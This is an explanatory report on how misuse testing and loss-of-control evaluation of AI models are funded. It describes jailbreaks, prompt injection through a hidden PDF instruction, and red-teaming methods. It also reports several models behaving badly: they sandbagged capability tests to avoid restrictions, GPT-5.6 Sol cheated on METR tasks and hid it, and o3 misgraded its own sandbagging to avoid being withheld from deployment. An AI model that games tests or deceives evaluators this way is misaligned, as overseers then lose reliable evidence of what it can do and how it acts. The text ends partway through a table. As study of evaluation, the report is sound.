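# Who Pays for Misuse Testing and Who Pays for Loss-of-Control Evaluation of AI Models

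## What misuse testing and loss-of-control evaluation measure

General-purpose AI models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write programs, answer laboratory questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Their developers look for dangers before release, and several also let outside organisations look. Some of this outside work is misuse testing, which examines how people might use a model to do harm. Some is loss-of-control evaluation, which examines how a model might act against its developer's intentions. A common claim is that clients pay for misuse testing, while loss-of-control evaluation depends on donations and government budgets and is neglected as a result. Whether this is true depends heavily on which tests are counted in each category.

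More than 100 independent experts worked on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review started by the governments at the AI Safety Summit. It divides the risks of these models into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on employment. Misuse here means malicious use. The report counts loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability.

### Misuse and safeguards

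Misuse is a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, such as a fraudster having a chatbot write emails in a bank's name. More serious forms include cyberattacks and weapons development. In 2025, several developers added protections to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines misuse more broadly as any use that departs from a system's intended purpose, malicious or not, and uses "intentional misuse" for deliberate harm.

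A safeguard is a measure meant to stop misuse. The developer may train the chatbot to refuse to write the fraudster's email, use a filter to catch the text before the user sees it, or notice the pattern of requests and close the account. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests models. Its guide to testing safeguards, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, separates safeguards that stop a user from getting harmful output, safeguards that keep dangerous users out altogether, and the maintenance that keeps both working as new attacks appear.

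A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a fraudster whose request for a scam email is refused might get the same email by asking for it as a sample for a staff course on spotting fraud. Jailbreaking has become harder, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users can still sometimes succeed by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

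Testing what a model can do is different from testing whether its safeguards hold. To learn whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, a tester wants the safeguards out of the way. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists breaking safeguards among the techniques for reaching a model's underlying abilities, and some developers lend testers a "helpful-only" version, which complies where the public version would refuse. The tester may then run a human uplift study, in which people attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task, some with the model and some with existing tools such as internet search. The difference in their results is the model's contribution. To test the safeguards, a tester attacks the system with its protections in place and records which attacks succeed, so a jailbreak is the finding rather than a way to reach the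 model's abilities.

Developers usually assess a model's capabilities first and its safeguards second. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, describes the second assessment as following if the model has crossed a danger threshold. According to AISI, the safeguard assessment starts from a written requirement. For example, a company rule against using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use, ideally with a statement of which attackers the developer has in mind. Testers can give the developer a list of successful attacks to fix one by one, but judging whether the safeguards meet the requirement is harder. For biology at least, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, finds no agreed way to tell whether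 safeguards are effective or to compare them across models.

### Loss of control and scheming

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. For example, a program that runs a firm's payments might keep paying a supplier after the finance staff tell it to stop, having changed the passwords they need to shut it out. If the program paid the wrong supplier but stopped when told, that would be a mistake rather than loss of control, because the staff could still stop it.

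Writers disagree about how severe a failure must be to count as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a much broader definition, under which developers have lost control once they can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no consensus in the literature that policymakers could act on. The payments program would probably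 meet the European definition while it was running uncontrolled, but would fall well short of the one in the *International AI Safety Report*. The definition used here is close to the European one because a test of a single model can provide evidence about the condition it describes.

Loss of control can also happen slowly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases in which people passively cede control, as well as cases in which AI systems actively undermine the measures meant to contain them. The active kind is the natural subject for an evaluator, because testing one model reveals little about how a society delegates to AI.

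A model is scheming when it covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend while appearing to comply. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models*, which describes joint work with the evaluator Apollo Research, compares such a model to a stock trader who wants to maximise earnings and could earn more by breaking the law. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* notes that a trader who breaks the law and covers his tracks can look more compliant than an honest trader who accepts lower gains. Good behaviour under observation is therefore weak evidence that a model is not scheming.

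"Loss-of-control evaluation" here covers three kinds of test. An autonomy evaluation measures how long or complex a task a model can complete without human help. An AI R&D evaluation measures how far a model can carry out or speed up AI research and development. This matters for control because automated research could produce more capable systems before their overseers are ready for them. A scheming-propensity evaluation tests for covert misbehaviour. In July 2026, for example, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page listed an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage.

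### Capability and propensity

A model's capability is what it can do when pushed, and its propensity is what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) makes the distinction in similar terms. A capability test, however thorough, cannot establish a model's propensity.

The distinction falls differently on the two fields. In misuse a human being supplies the bad intention, so it is enough to know what the model can do and whether the safeguards would let the attacker have it. In loss of control the intention, or whatever stands in for one, has to come from somewhere else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly names three conditions that must hold together: the system has capabilities that could undermine human control, it has a propensity to use them that way, and people have deployed it where it has the access and the permissions to do damage. An evaluator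 who measures only the capabilities has examined one condition of the three. (Someone could also instruct a system to escape control. That is a person using AI to cause harm, so long as harm is what they want, and it belongs with misuse.)

Propensity is also harder to quantify. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) observes that evaluation has concentrated on capabilities, and attributes this to the lack of a formal model for propensities as simple as the one for abilities. The ability model comes from item response theory, the statistics behind school examinations. In its simplest form, the probability of success on a question is 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b)), where θ is the ability of the person or system and b is the difficulty of the question. This probability always rises with ability, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. A financial adviser, for example, can be too cautious or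 too reckless, and the right amount of caution depends on the client. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* therefore gives each question a lower and an upper bound, and estimates an AI model's θ from how its answers fare against those intervals. When the upper bound is infinite, this method gives the same curve as the ability model.

This method is promising but still some way from measuring scheming. Its first published rubrics covered four traits: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. Scheming, if it occurs, involves hiding, and a model has little reason to hide any of these traits.

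A capability test assumes that the model is performing as well as it can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment, so an undetected propensity to underperform can make a capability result misleading. Evidence of capability can also be mistaken for evidence of propensity. In December 2024 Apollo Research reported that several leading models were capable of scheming when strongly nudged to pursue a goal. Because the models were nudged, the experiment shows what they could do but not how often they would do it otherwise.

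### Who the outside evaluators are

An outside evaluator is an organisation other than the developer that tests a model, whoever pays for the work. Most test from a distance, though a few now work inside a developer as embedded evaluators. They come in four kinds:

- A venture-funded firm raises money from investors and sells testing as a business, as Irregular and Gray Swan do.
- A consultancy, such as Deloitte, sells expert hours to clients in many industries and takes on AI testing as one job among others.
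- A nonprofit has no shareholders and may live on gifts, on fees or on both; METR, which studies autonomy, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks, are examples.
- A government institute works on a public budget, like AISI in Britain or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States.

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the dedicated nonprofits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people full time on the safety of the most advanced models. Whether an organisation is a nonprofit or a government institute is a poor guide to which kind of test it runs. SecureBio, a nonprofit, works largely on misuse. AISI, a government institute, has listed chemical, biological and cyber misuse among its priorities, along with autonomous systems that might limit human oversight.

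Some outside work involves no testing. A researcher at Redwood Research who posts as Buck on the forum LessWrong distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. Apollo's scheming evaluations and attacks on misuse filters generate facts. METR analysed evidence when it reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and that evidence came mostly from Anthropic itself. Buck finds it odd that papers on auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, so often treat the two as one, since they may require quite different skills. The distinction matters for funding because a review may need little computing power but a great deal of confidential access, and a count of tests would not include it.

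### Sorting tests by the question they answer

Cyber skill is hard to assign to just one of the two fields. The ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software is useful to a criminal, and it would also be useful to a model that was resisting shutdown or copying itself to another machine. The *International AI Safety Report* lists offensive skills that could keep people from regaining control among the capabilities relevant to loss of control, and the *Singapore Consensus* discusses agents with high levels of cyber autonomy under the same heading.

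Misuse testing and loss-of-control evaluation overlap in their tests as much as in the skills they measure. Evaluators often use "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model must find a piece of text, the flag, hidden in a target computer system. AISI values the format because it suits many skills and levels of difficulty and because a computer can score it by checking whether the model found the flag. The score alone doesn't show whether the evaluator was concerned about a person misusing the model or about the model acting outside human control.

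The rest of this report therefore classifies each test by the question it is used to answer, not by the skill it exercises. This rule is workable because AISI designs its evaluations around specific pathways to harm, and each pathway either involves a malicious person or does not.

| Test | Question it answers | Classified as |
|---|---|---|
| A person with little training attempts a break-in exercise with a model's help | How much does the model add to a human attacker? | Misuse |
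| A model attempts to break out of the closed system in which it is running | Could the model get past the people supervising it? | Loss of control |
| Testers try to get weapons advice past a filter | Would the safeguards stop a malicious customer? | Misuse (safeguard testing) |
| Testers try to get forbidden actions past monitors that watch a developer's own AI agents | Would the developer catch its model misbehaving? | Loss of control |
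| A model works alone on a software project that takes a person many hours | How much can the model do without human help? | Loss of control (autonomy) |

The filter and the monitors are the clearest example, because testers do almost the same daily work on both. The difference is whom each defence is meant to stop.

A weakness of the rule is that some tests belong under both headings. Some evaluators use the scores from one set of cyber exercises to draw conclusions about both misuse by attackers and the model's autonomy. A client who pays for such a test out of fear of hackers also gets some evidence about loss of control without intending to.

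### The claim in three parts

The common claim about money contains three statements, and each could be true while the others are false:

1. Clients pay mainly for misuse testing.
2. Loss-of-control evaluation depends on philanthropy and government.
3. The difference leaves risks uncovered.

The claim that clients pay mainly for misuse testing is about proportions. It would still hold if a few developers bought scheming evaluations, but not if developers bought them routinely and on a similar scale to misuse testing. The claim could be checked against contracts and prices, which are mostly confidential, and against system cards, the documents that developers publish with a model to report its tests and safeguards. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, so the absence of an evaluator's name proves little.

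Taking money from philanthropy and government does not by itself show that an evaluator depends on it. An evaluator may live on grants because no client would pay, or because it turns clients away to protect its independence, and only the first reason would show that the market has failed. Brundage and colleagues describe the funding of AI assessment organisations in general as a combination of philanthropy and payments from developers. They do not break down the funding by type of test, and the claim of dependence can't be judged without that breakdown.

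Even if clients paid for much more of one kind of evaluation than the other, that would not show that risks were going untested, because donors and governments might pay for everything that clients leave out. A risk can also go untested when money is available, because a developer withholds access or because nobody yet knows how to measure the propensity in question. Showing that a lack of funding caused a gap would require finding an evaluation that someone was able and permitted to carry out, but that did not happen because nobody paid for it.

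## How safeguard testing is bought and sold

Clients pay for some misuse testing. Several firms openly sell safeguard testing, name their clients and announce the capital they raise. Their own material shows clearly what a client receives but little about what the client pays.

### One engagement from start to finish

Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot and worries that fraudsters will use it to write emails in a bank's name. The developer hires an outside firm to try to get past the model's trained refusals and the filter on its replies. Testing firms advertise this kind of service.

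The two sides first agree on a scope, writing down which requests the safeguards should block, which version of the chatbot the firm will attack, how long it will keep trying and what will count as a success. They need to define success carefully, because a chatbot might refuse to name the bank and still write the rest of the email. Scopes can be far wider than this one. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, a sales page for model developers, offers hundreds of categories of harm with many variations on each, adapted to the client's policies.

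Next the developer gives the firm access to the chatbot with its safeguards switched on. The firm needs little more than a customer's ability to send requests and read the replies. It doesn't need the developer's training records. A developer that hasn't yet chosen its filter may give the firm several versions of the chatbot to test, and Gray Swan offers to compare scores across safeguard configurations and against other companies' models.

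Then people and programs attack the chatbot, which the industry calls red teaming. A typical program is a language model that sends a request, reads the reply, changes the request and tries again, far more often than a person could. People are better at inventing new approaches. Gray Swan gets many of its human attackers from Arena, an online competition with more than 15,000 participants. A developer can commission a challenge on the risks it cares about, or hire some of the top performers to work in private. According to the company's funding announcement, *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), Arena has produced more than a million records of attacks, which Gray Swan uses to train its automated attacker and its protective software.

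If the chatbot can read documents or use other software, the firm will also try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the AI will read as part of its work. The Paypers' *Rein Security secures USD 25 mln Series A* describes a case from the security company Rein, in which a large company's onboarding agent opened a PDF with a hidden instruction to act outside its role. Rein says it detected and blocked the action. Whoever planted the instruction was misusing the AI, while the employee who gave the agent the PDF may have done nothing wrong.

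Testers grade the failures they find by severity. A finished scam email that a bank's customers would believe is a severe failure, and a vague outline of one is minor. Gray Swan promises its private clients reproducible transcripts, severity grades and raw data on every attempt. The developer's engineers need the transcripts to see the failure for themselves, and the grades help them decide what to fix first.

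The developer is usually responsible for repairs, and can train the model on the attacks that worked or adjust the filter. Some testing firms also sell repairs. Gray Swan sells Cygnal, which blocks dangerous behaviour while an AI system is running. It also offers developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, a form of training meant to make safety measures harder to remove. Buying the test and the repair from one firm is convenient for the client, but it gives the firm a reason to emphasise the weaknesses that its own product fixes.

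Finally, the firm tests the repaired chatbot. It repeats the original attacks and should also try new ones, because a filter that now blocks the old attacks may still let reworded ones through.

### Attack success rate

The usual summary of such a test is the attack success rate, the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts. In the hypothetical engagement, the results might look like this:

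| Test | Attempts | Successes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attempts, before the repair | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| Same attempts, after the repair | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| New attempts, after the repair | 200 | 18 | 9% |

The developer can now write in its system card that an outside firm made 400 attempts to obtain fraudulent emails and that repairs cut the success rate from 15% to 3%. A sales document could say that the repairs stopped 80% of the successful attacks, since successes fell from 60 to 12. Both statements are true, but the 9% success rate on new attacks is a better guide to what will happen after release, because real fraudsters won't limit themselves to attacks the developer has already seen. A reader who sees only the 3% figure can't tell that the repairs worked much less well on new attacks.

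Even a low success rate may offer little protection against a patient attacker. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At the original rate of 15%, a fraudster who tries 20 times has a 96% chance of getting the email. At 9% the chance is still 85%, and at 3% it is 46%. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker who finds a wording that works can use it again, and one whose account the developer closes may have to stop early. It is therefore useful to know how much effort a success takes as well as the success rate, and Gray Swan advertises a measure of effort too.

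The rate also depends on which attacks the firm tries. A firm that makes many weak attempts will report a lower rate than one that makes a few good attempts against the same chatbot, so rates from different firms are comparable only if the firms used the same attacks. A chatbot that refused everything would score a perfect 0%, but it would also refuse legitimate requests, such as a bank employee's request for a sample scam email to use in staff training. A sensible client therefore also asks how many harmless requests the repaired safeguards refuse.

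Some misuse testing measures the model's abilities and yields no attack success rate. For example, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the cyber-risk firm Irregular, measured how well OpenAI's model could carry out cyberattacks. It concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, although the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion, one of the skills tested, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. A high score shows the developer how strong the safeguards around the model need to be, but does not identify a particular flaw to fix.

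### What developers and deployers want

Developers want to hear about failures while there is still time to fix them, and they want evidence that outsiders will believe. Gray Swan advertises a steady supply of attacks for safety teams to train against and findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card" (a model card is much the same as a system card). For developers entering regulated fields, it also offers documentation meant to satisfy regulators and auditors. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular* reports that Irregular's customers value its speed, its defences against misuse, and the compliance standards it writes for them. Sequoia has invested in Irregular, so its account is hardly neutral, but the mention of compliance fits what Gray Swan advertises.

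Most companies that use AI build a product, such as a customer service chatbot, on a model someone else trained and connect it to their own data. David Haber, the head of the security firm Lakera, told Fortune (2024) that this creates challenges existing security teams had not faced before. An airline, for example, will care a great deal if its chatbot reveals one passenger's booking to another, but may have no interest in whether the underlying model could help a fraudster write emails.

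Such companies often want continuous protection as well as a test. Dina (2026), in *Schwartz*, describes how the work of Alice, an Israeli testing firm, changes after a model's release. Before release, Alice's researchers try to make the model misbehave for its developer. Afterwards, the companies that deploy the model add their own policies and run simulated attacks to look for data leaks and breaches of compliance rules. The security firm Dreadnode sells Spyglass, which, according to SecurityWeek, lets organisations keep probing AI systems after deployment. Cygnal also works on live systems, enforcing rules that each client writes.

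A chief information security officer, the executive responsible for protecting a company's computers and data, often signs the contract. Madrona's *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* claims that these executives want to approve the use of AI agents and are looking for tools that would let them do so. The passage explains why Madrona, which co-led an investment in Gray Swan, expects companies to buy, but it does not document actual purchases.

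Some of this demand is close to demand for loss-of-control testing. Haber told Fortune that Lakera makes sure its clients' applications "do not take any unintended actions", and a company whose agent deletes customer records may not much care whether an attacker told it to. But the products mostly guard against hostile outsiders and breaches of company policy. They are not designed to detect whether a model has hidden aims of its own, so a company that bought all of them could still learn very little about scheming.

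### Four testing firms

Gray Swan grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University. In a May 2026 announcement, it named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as users of its platform and said that it had more than 20 customers among developers and other large companies, and that 11 recent system cards cited its work. The citations are the easiest of these claims to check, because system cards are public. Its tests of AI agents cover harmful tool use, prompt injection and failures to prioritize instructions in the right order. Gray Swan presents these as tests against attackers, although an agent that disobeys its operator's instructions could be a control problem. Its page for model developers lists no autonomy or scheming evaluations.

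Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, comes closer to loss-of-control evaluation. In its funding announcement, Irregular (2025) describes two services: simulations of how people could misuse a model in cyber operations, and tests of how well the model resists attack. The same announcement talks of evaluating how models "may themselves carry out real world threats", including autonomous offensive actions. Such a test could serve either purpose, but Irregular mostly writes about misuse. Omer Nevo, its co-founder, told Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* in September 2026 that the company also works with governments "to ensure human control over AI models when they behave unpredictably". That does describe loss of control, though Nevo named governments, as well as companies, as the clients for it. (Models from four developers broke into outside systems during Irregular's own tests,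 as Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reported.)

Irregular's list of partners includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government. *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, published by Irregular, says that OpenAI cited Irregular's evaluations in several system cards and that Google DeepMind used Irregular's platform for research on cyberattacks. But a year later Nevo told Globes that Google and OpenAI "have become our clients", which suggests that they had not been clients before. He may have been speaking loosely, but if not, a citation in a system card does not prove that the developer paid for the work, and lists of famous partners are weaker evidence of a market than they appear.

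Haize Labs, which Leonard Tang started in 2024, was smaller and sold to a wider range of companies. When it was sold, *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* (Dina, 2026) listed its products as red teaming, filters, evaluation and observability tools (which record what an AI system does in use). *Beacon buys New York’s Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (Scott, 2026) names Air Canada, Anthropic, Deloitte, Epic Games and OpenAI among Haize's clients. An airline and a games company have little use for research on scheming, but both have chatbots that customers might abuse. Neither article mentions autonomy or scheming evaluations.

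Alice has the longest commercial history of the four. SiliconANGLE's *Alice raises $140M as its AI security business grows more than 500%* (2026) dates its start to 2018, when it began helping consumer websites deal with fraud rings, extremist networks and coordinated manipulation. It was called ActiveFence until this year, and it now uses its archive of harmful material to attack AI models. SecurityWeek reports that more than 150 specialists work in its research lab. Alice (2026) claims 8 of the 10 top AI developers as clients and names Anthropic, Google and Cohere, but its chief executive, Noam Schwartz, would not tell Bloomberg which models it had tested. Alice's work before a release includes looking for behaviour the developer did not intend. That could in principle extend to loss of control, but Dina's examples are jailbreaks and prompt injection.

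### Companies that buy or invest in testing firms

Some buyers want the testing firm itself, or at least its technology inside their own products. On 17 September 2026 Beacon Software, a Toronto company that buys small software businesses and adds AI to them, announced that it had acquired Haize Labs for an undisclosed price. Tang became Beacon's vice president of AI research, and his team became its applied research group, formed to make AI reliable across Beacon's 45 software companies, which serve businesses such as campgrounds and construction firms. Simplify's *Haize Labs*, a profile on a jobs website, notes that Beacon announced no plan for Haize's existing customers. If Haize stops selling to outsiders, Anthropic and OpenAI will have one fewer supplier.

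In a much larger deal, with a public price, Dynatrace agreed in August 2026 to buy Arize for $915 million in cash and stock (Whiting, 2026, *Dynatrace Boosts Its AI Observability Portfolio With Arize Acquisition*). Dynatrace sells software for monitoring computer systems, and developers of AI applications use Arize's platform to evaluate them during development and in use. The price shows what a buyer will pay for tools for checking whether AI products work, but it is a poor guide to what a safeguard-testing firm would fetch, because this work is closer to quality control than to red teaming.

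Other companies have invested in testing firms without buying them outright. Snowflake's investment arm joined Gray Swan's funding round, and Snowflake has built Gray Swan's protection into its data platform for businesses. According to press reports, the new investors in Alice include SentinelOne, a listed cybersecurity company. Dina points out that SentinelOne now owns part of a firm that sells to the same customers. AI developers may buy testing firms too. Dina's article on Haize links to an earlier story about OpenAI acquiring Promptfoo, another AI security company. A developer that owns its testers no longer gets outside evidence from them, however good their work is.

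### Revenue and venture capital

Venture capital reflects what investors expect clients to buy later, so the amount a firm has raised can differ greatly from its revenue from clients so far. None of the four firms has published what a developer pays for a single engagement, and only two have disclosed any revenue figure.

| Firm | Capital raised | Revenue, by the firm's own account | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
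| Alice | $280 million in total | Nearing $100 million in annual recurring revenue (August 2026) | Alice |
| Irregular | $80 million by September 2025 | "Millions" a year (September 2025) | Irregular |
| Gray Swan | $40 million in its May 2026 round | Undisclosed | Link |
| Haize Labs | $12.5 million in its 2024 seed round | Undisclosed | Simplify |

Alice's figure is by far the largest and the hardest to interpret. It is annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of a company's current subscriptions, and it combines AI testing with Alice's other work. Alice says it protects more than three billion people online, which suggests that it still does a good deal of work for consumer websites. SiliconANGLE's headline reports growth of more than 500% in the AI security business, but the size of that business can't be calculated from a growth rate alone.

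Valuations are even less certain. Schwartz told Bloomberg that Alice's latest round valued the company at close to $1 billion, while Calcalist put it at $700 million to $800 million. Globes reported in September 2026 that Irregular was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, which would be $30 million for each of its 50 employees, but the round was not yet final. Irregular may well have grown since it reported "millions" in revenue a year earlier, and Nevo says that its work for the big developers has expanded, but a valuation of that size must depend mainly on customers it does not yet have.

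Those expected customers are mostly companies that deploy AI. There are few large AI developers, but almost any business might run an AI agent. HiddenLayer raised $100 million in September 2026 to expand its protection for AI systems in use, including coding agents (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). Mindgard, which tests AI systems for security weaknesses, raised $30 million to expand its engineering, sales and marketing (Lancaster University, *Major funding boost for Lancaster AI spin-out company*). The research firm Gartner projects that the market for securing AI will reach nearly $4.8 billion in 2027, up 68.7% on 2026 (quoted by The Paypers), which implies about $2.8 billion for 2026. Testing models before release is only part of that market.

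A contract with a developer can also help a testing firm sell to other companies. An investor in Gray Swan argues in the funding announcement that few security companies have AI developers as customers, and that corporate security teams now want the same standard. Madrona adds that Gray Swan's product and its work for developers "are the same work", because the attacks people devise against new models also improve the software it sells to everyone else. Such a firm could afford to test a developer's model cheaply, or even at a loss, and recover the cost from banks and retailers. Without prices, it is impossible to say whether any firm does this.

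Developers also pay for measurement that has little to do with safety. LMArena runs a website where people compare the answers of different AI models, and it sells evaluations based on these users' preferences. LMArena (2026) reported that its annualised run rate passed $30 million in December 2025, less than four months after it launched its first paid product. A run rate scales recent sales up to a full year, so LMArena was selling about $2.5 million a month and had not yet earned $30 million. It names OpenAI, Google and xAI as clients, which use the results to make their models more appealing to users, and it also sells to other businesses.

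LMArena reached that pace within a few months of Irregular describing its own annual revenue as "millions". The comparison is rough, because the companies reported different quantities and LMArena does not say how much of its income comes from developers. Still, it suggests that developers will readily pay for measurements that help them improve a product. Safeguard testing offers some of the same benefit, since each successful attack reveals a weakness the developer can fix.

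## What a loss-of-control evaluation requires and delivers

A safeguard test gives the developer a list of attacks to defend against, while a loss-of-control evaluation more often produces an estimate or a judgement, such as how long a task the model can complete alone or whether it could automate AI research. For this, an evaluator may need timings of skilled people doing the same tasks, the model's private reasoning and records of how the developer trained it, most of which a safeguard tester doesn't need.

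### Autonomy and the time horizon

The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The time horizon is not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. A model might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes.

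The evaluator needs software tasks that range from minutes to many hours, and skilled people to do them against the clock. The model then attempts the same tasks inside a harness, a program that lets it run commands and see the results. Finally METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is the same examination curve from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty of the question. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so the probability of success is one half.

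Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and β is 0.6. The curve predicts a 77% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 23% chance on a sixteen-hour task. The chance reaches 80% only on tasks of about 48 minutes or less, so the model can't be relied on to complete four-hour tasks.

The method works only if the model fails enough of the tasks in the set. Once a model succeeds at nearly all of them, its horizon is near or beyond the length of the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on a handful of results from those tasks.

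Cheating made this problem much worse in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol packed code into its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on the same harness, and the estimate turned on how it scored those attempts:

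| How METR scored cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

An estimate of 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. The highest estimate, nearly seven working weeks, is more than twenty times as long.

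No scoring rule is clearly right. A model that steals an answer might also have been able to work it out, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval exceeds five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

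Other models also cheat, at very different rates. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built the CheatBench benchmark to measure how often models cheat. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives cheating probabilities from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. If those rates carried over to METR's tasks, a comparison of two models' time horizons could depend heavily on the scoring rule. Instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduce cheating, and METR believes the wording of a task also affects how often a model cheats.

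The failed measurement still gave some evidence about the model's propensity to misbehave. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol cheat and conceal misbehaviour. It was somewhat reassured by how visible this was, reasoning that OpenAI's monitoring would probably also catch worse behaviour. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to evade detection.

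### AI research and development

The direct way to evaluate a model's AI R&D ability is to give the model and a group of experts the same research problems and compare their results. A cheaper method is to estimate that ability from the model's time horizon, as METR did for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

METR tested the new model on METR's own software tasks and used the time people take to complete them as the human comparison. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR had already judged that incremental improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to automate AI R&D or to cause "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and keeps running outside anyone's control. It therefore only had to establish that the new model was such an improvement. Because the horizon was on trend and METR knew of no change to the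 model's design, training incentives or available tools that would change its earlier judgement, it concluded that the risk was low.

This argument needs a reliable time horizon, and METR didn't have one for GPT-5.6 Sol. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these, METR concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI R&D and fell short of the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Both conclusions are plausible, but they rest partly on OpenAI's own figures.

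Even a reliable time horizon would be indirect evidence of research ability, because research also involves choosing a question and deciding whether a strange result matters. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, argues from an earlier METR experiment that success on set tasks may not carry over to real work. METR randomly assigned software developers' tasks to be done with or without AI tools, and the developers took longer with the tools. That trial used tools from early 2025, and the slowdown may well have disappeared since. A new trial could test this, but it would need many hours from working developers, and someone would have to repeat it as the tools improved.

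### The Apollo–OpenAI study of scheming

METR focused on capabilities in its June evaluation because it considers them the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for now. Apollo Research works mainly on propensity. Its best-documented work with a developer is a study of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, which it published with OpenAI in September 2025.

The study measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. These include lying, sabotage and sandbagging (underperforming on purpose). Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, treats covert actions as a proxy for scheming in his talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* (Hobbhahn, 2025). Full scheming would involve pursuing a hidden aim over a long period, whereas the study's scenarios take five to ten steps.

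In one scenario, o3 has to grade a transcript of itself sandbagging another evaluation. The instructions warn that OpenAI won't deploy the model if anyone discovers the sandbagging, and claim that nobody can check its reasoning. Nobody gives the model a goal, so anything it does to protect itself comes from preferences it acquired in training. Apollo Research reports that in rare cases o3 believed the claim about its reasoning and deliberately misgraded the transcript. Without access to that reasoning, an evaluator might have thought the wrong grade was an honest mistake.

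The researchers then tried to train the behaviour away. They first trained the models on examples of reasoning that applied written rules against covert action. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and receives a reward for good attempts. Hobbhahn explains that the team rewarded only the model's actions, not its reasoning, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to write it for the grader. He concedes that the first stage put some pressure on the reasoning. The team tested the models on separate scenarios so that a model could not score well just by remembering its training.

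Across 26 evaluations, the average rate of covert action fell about thirtyfold:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
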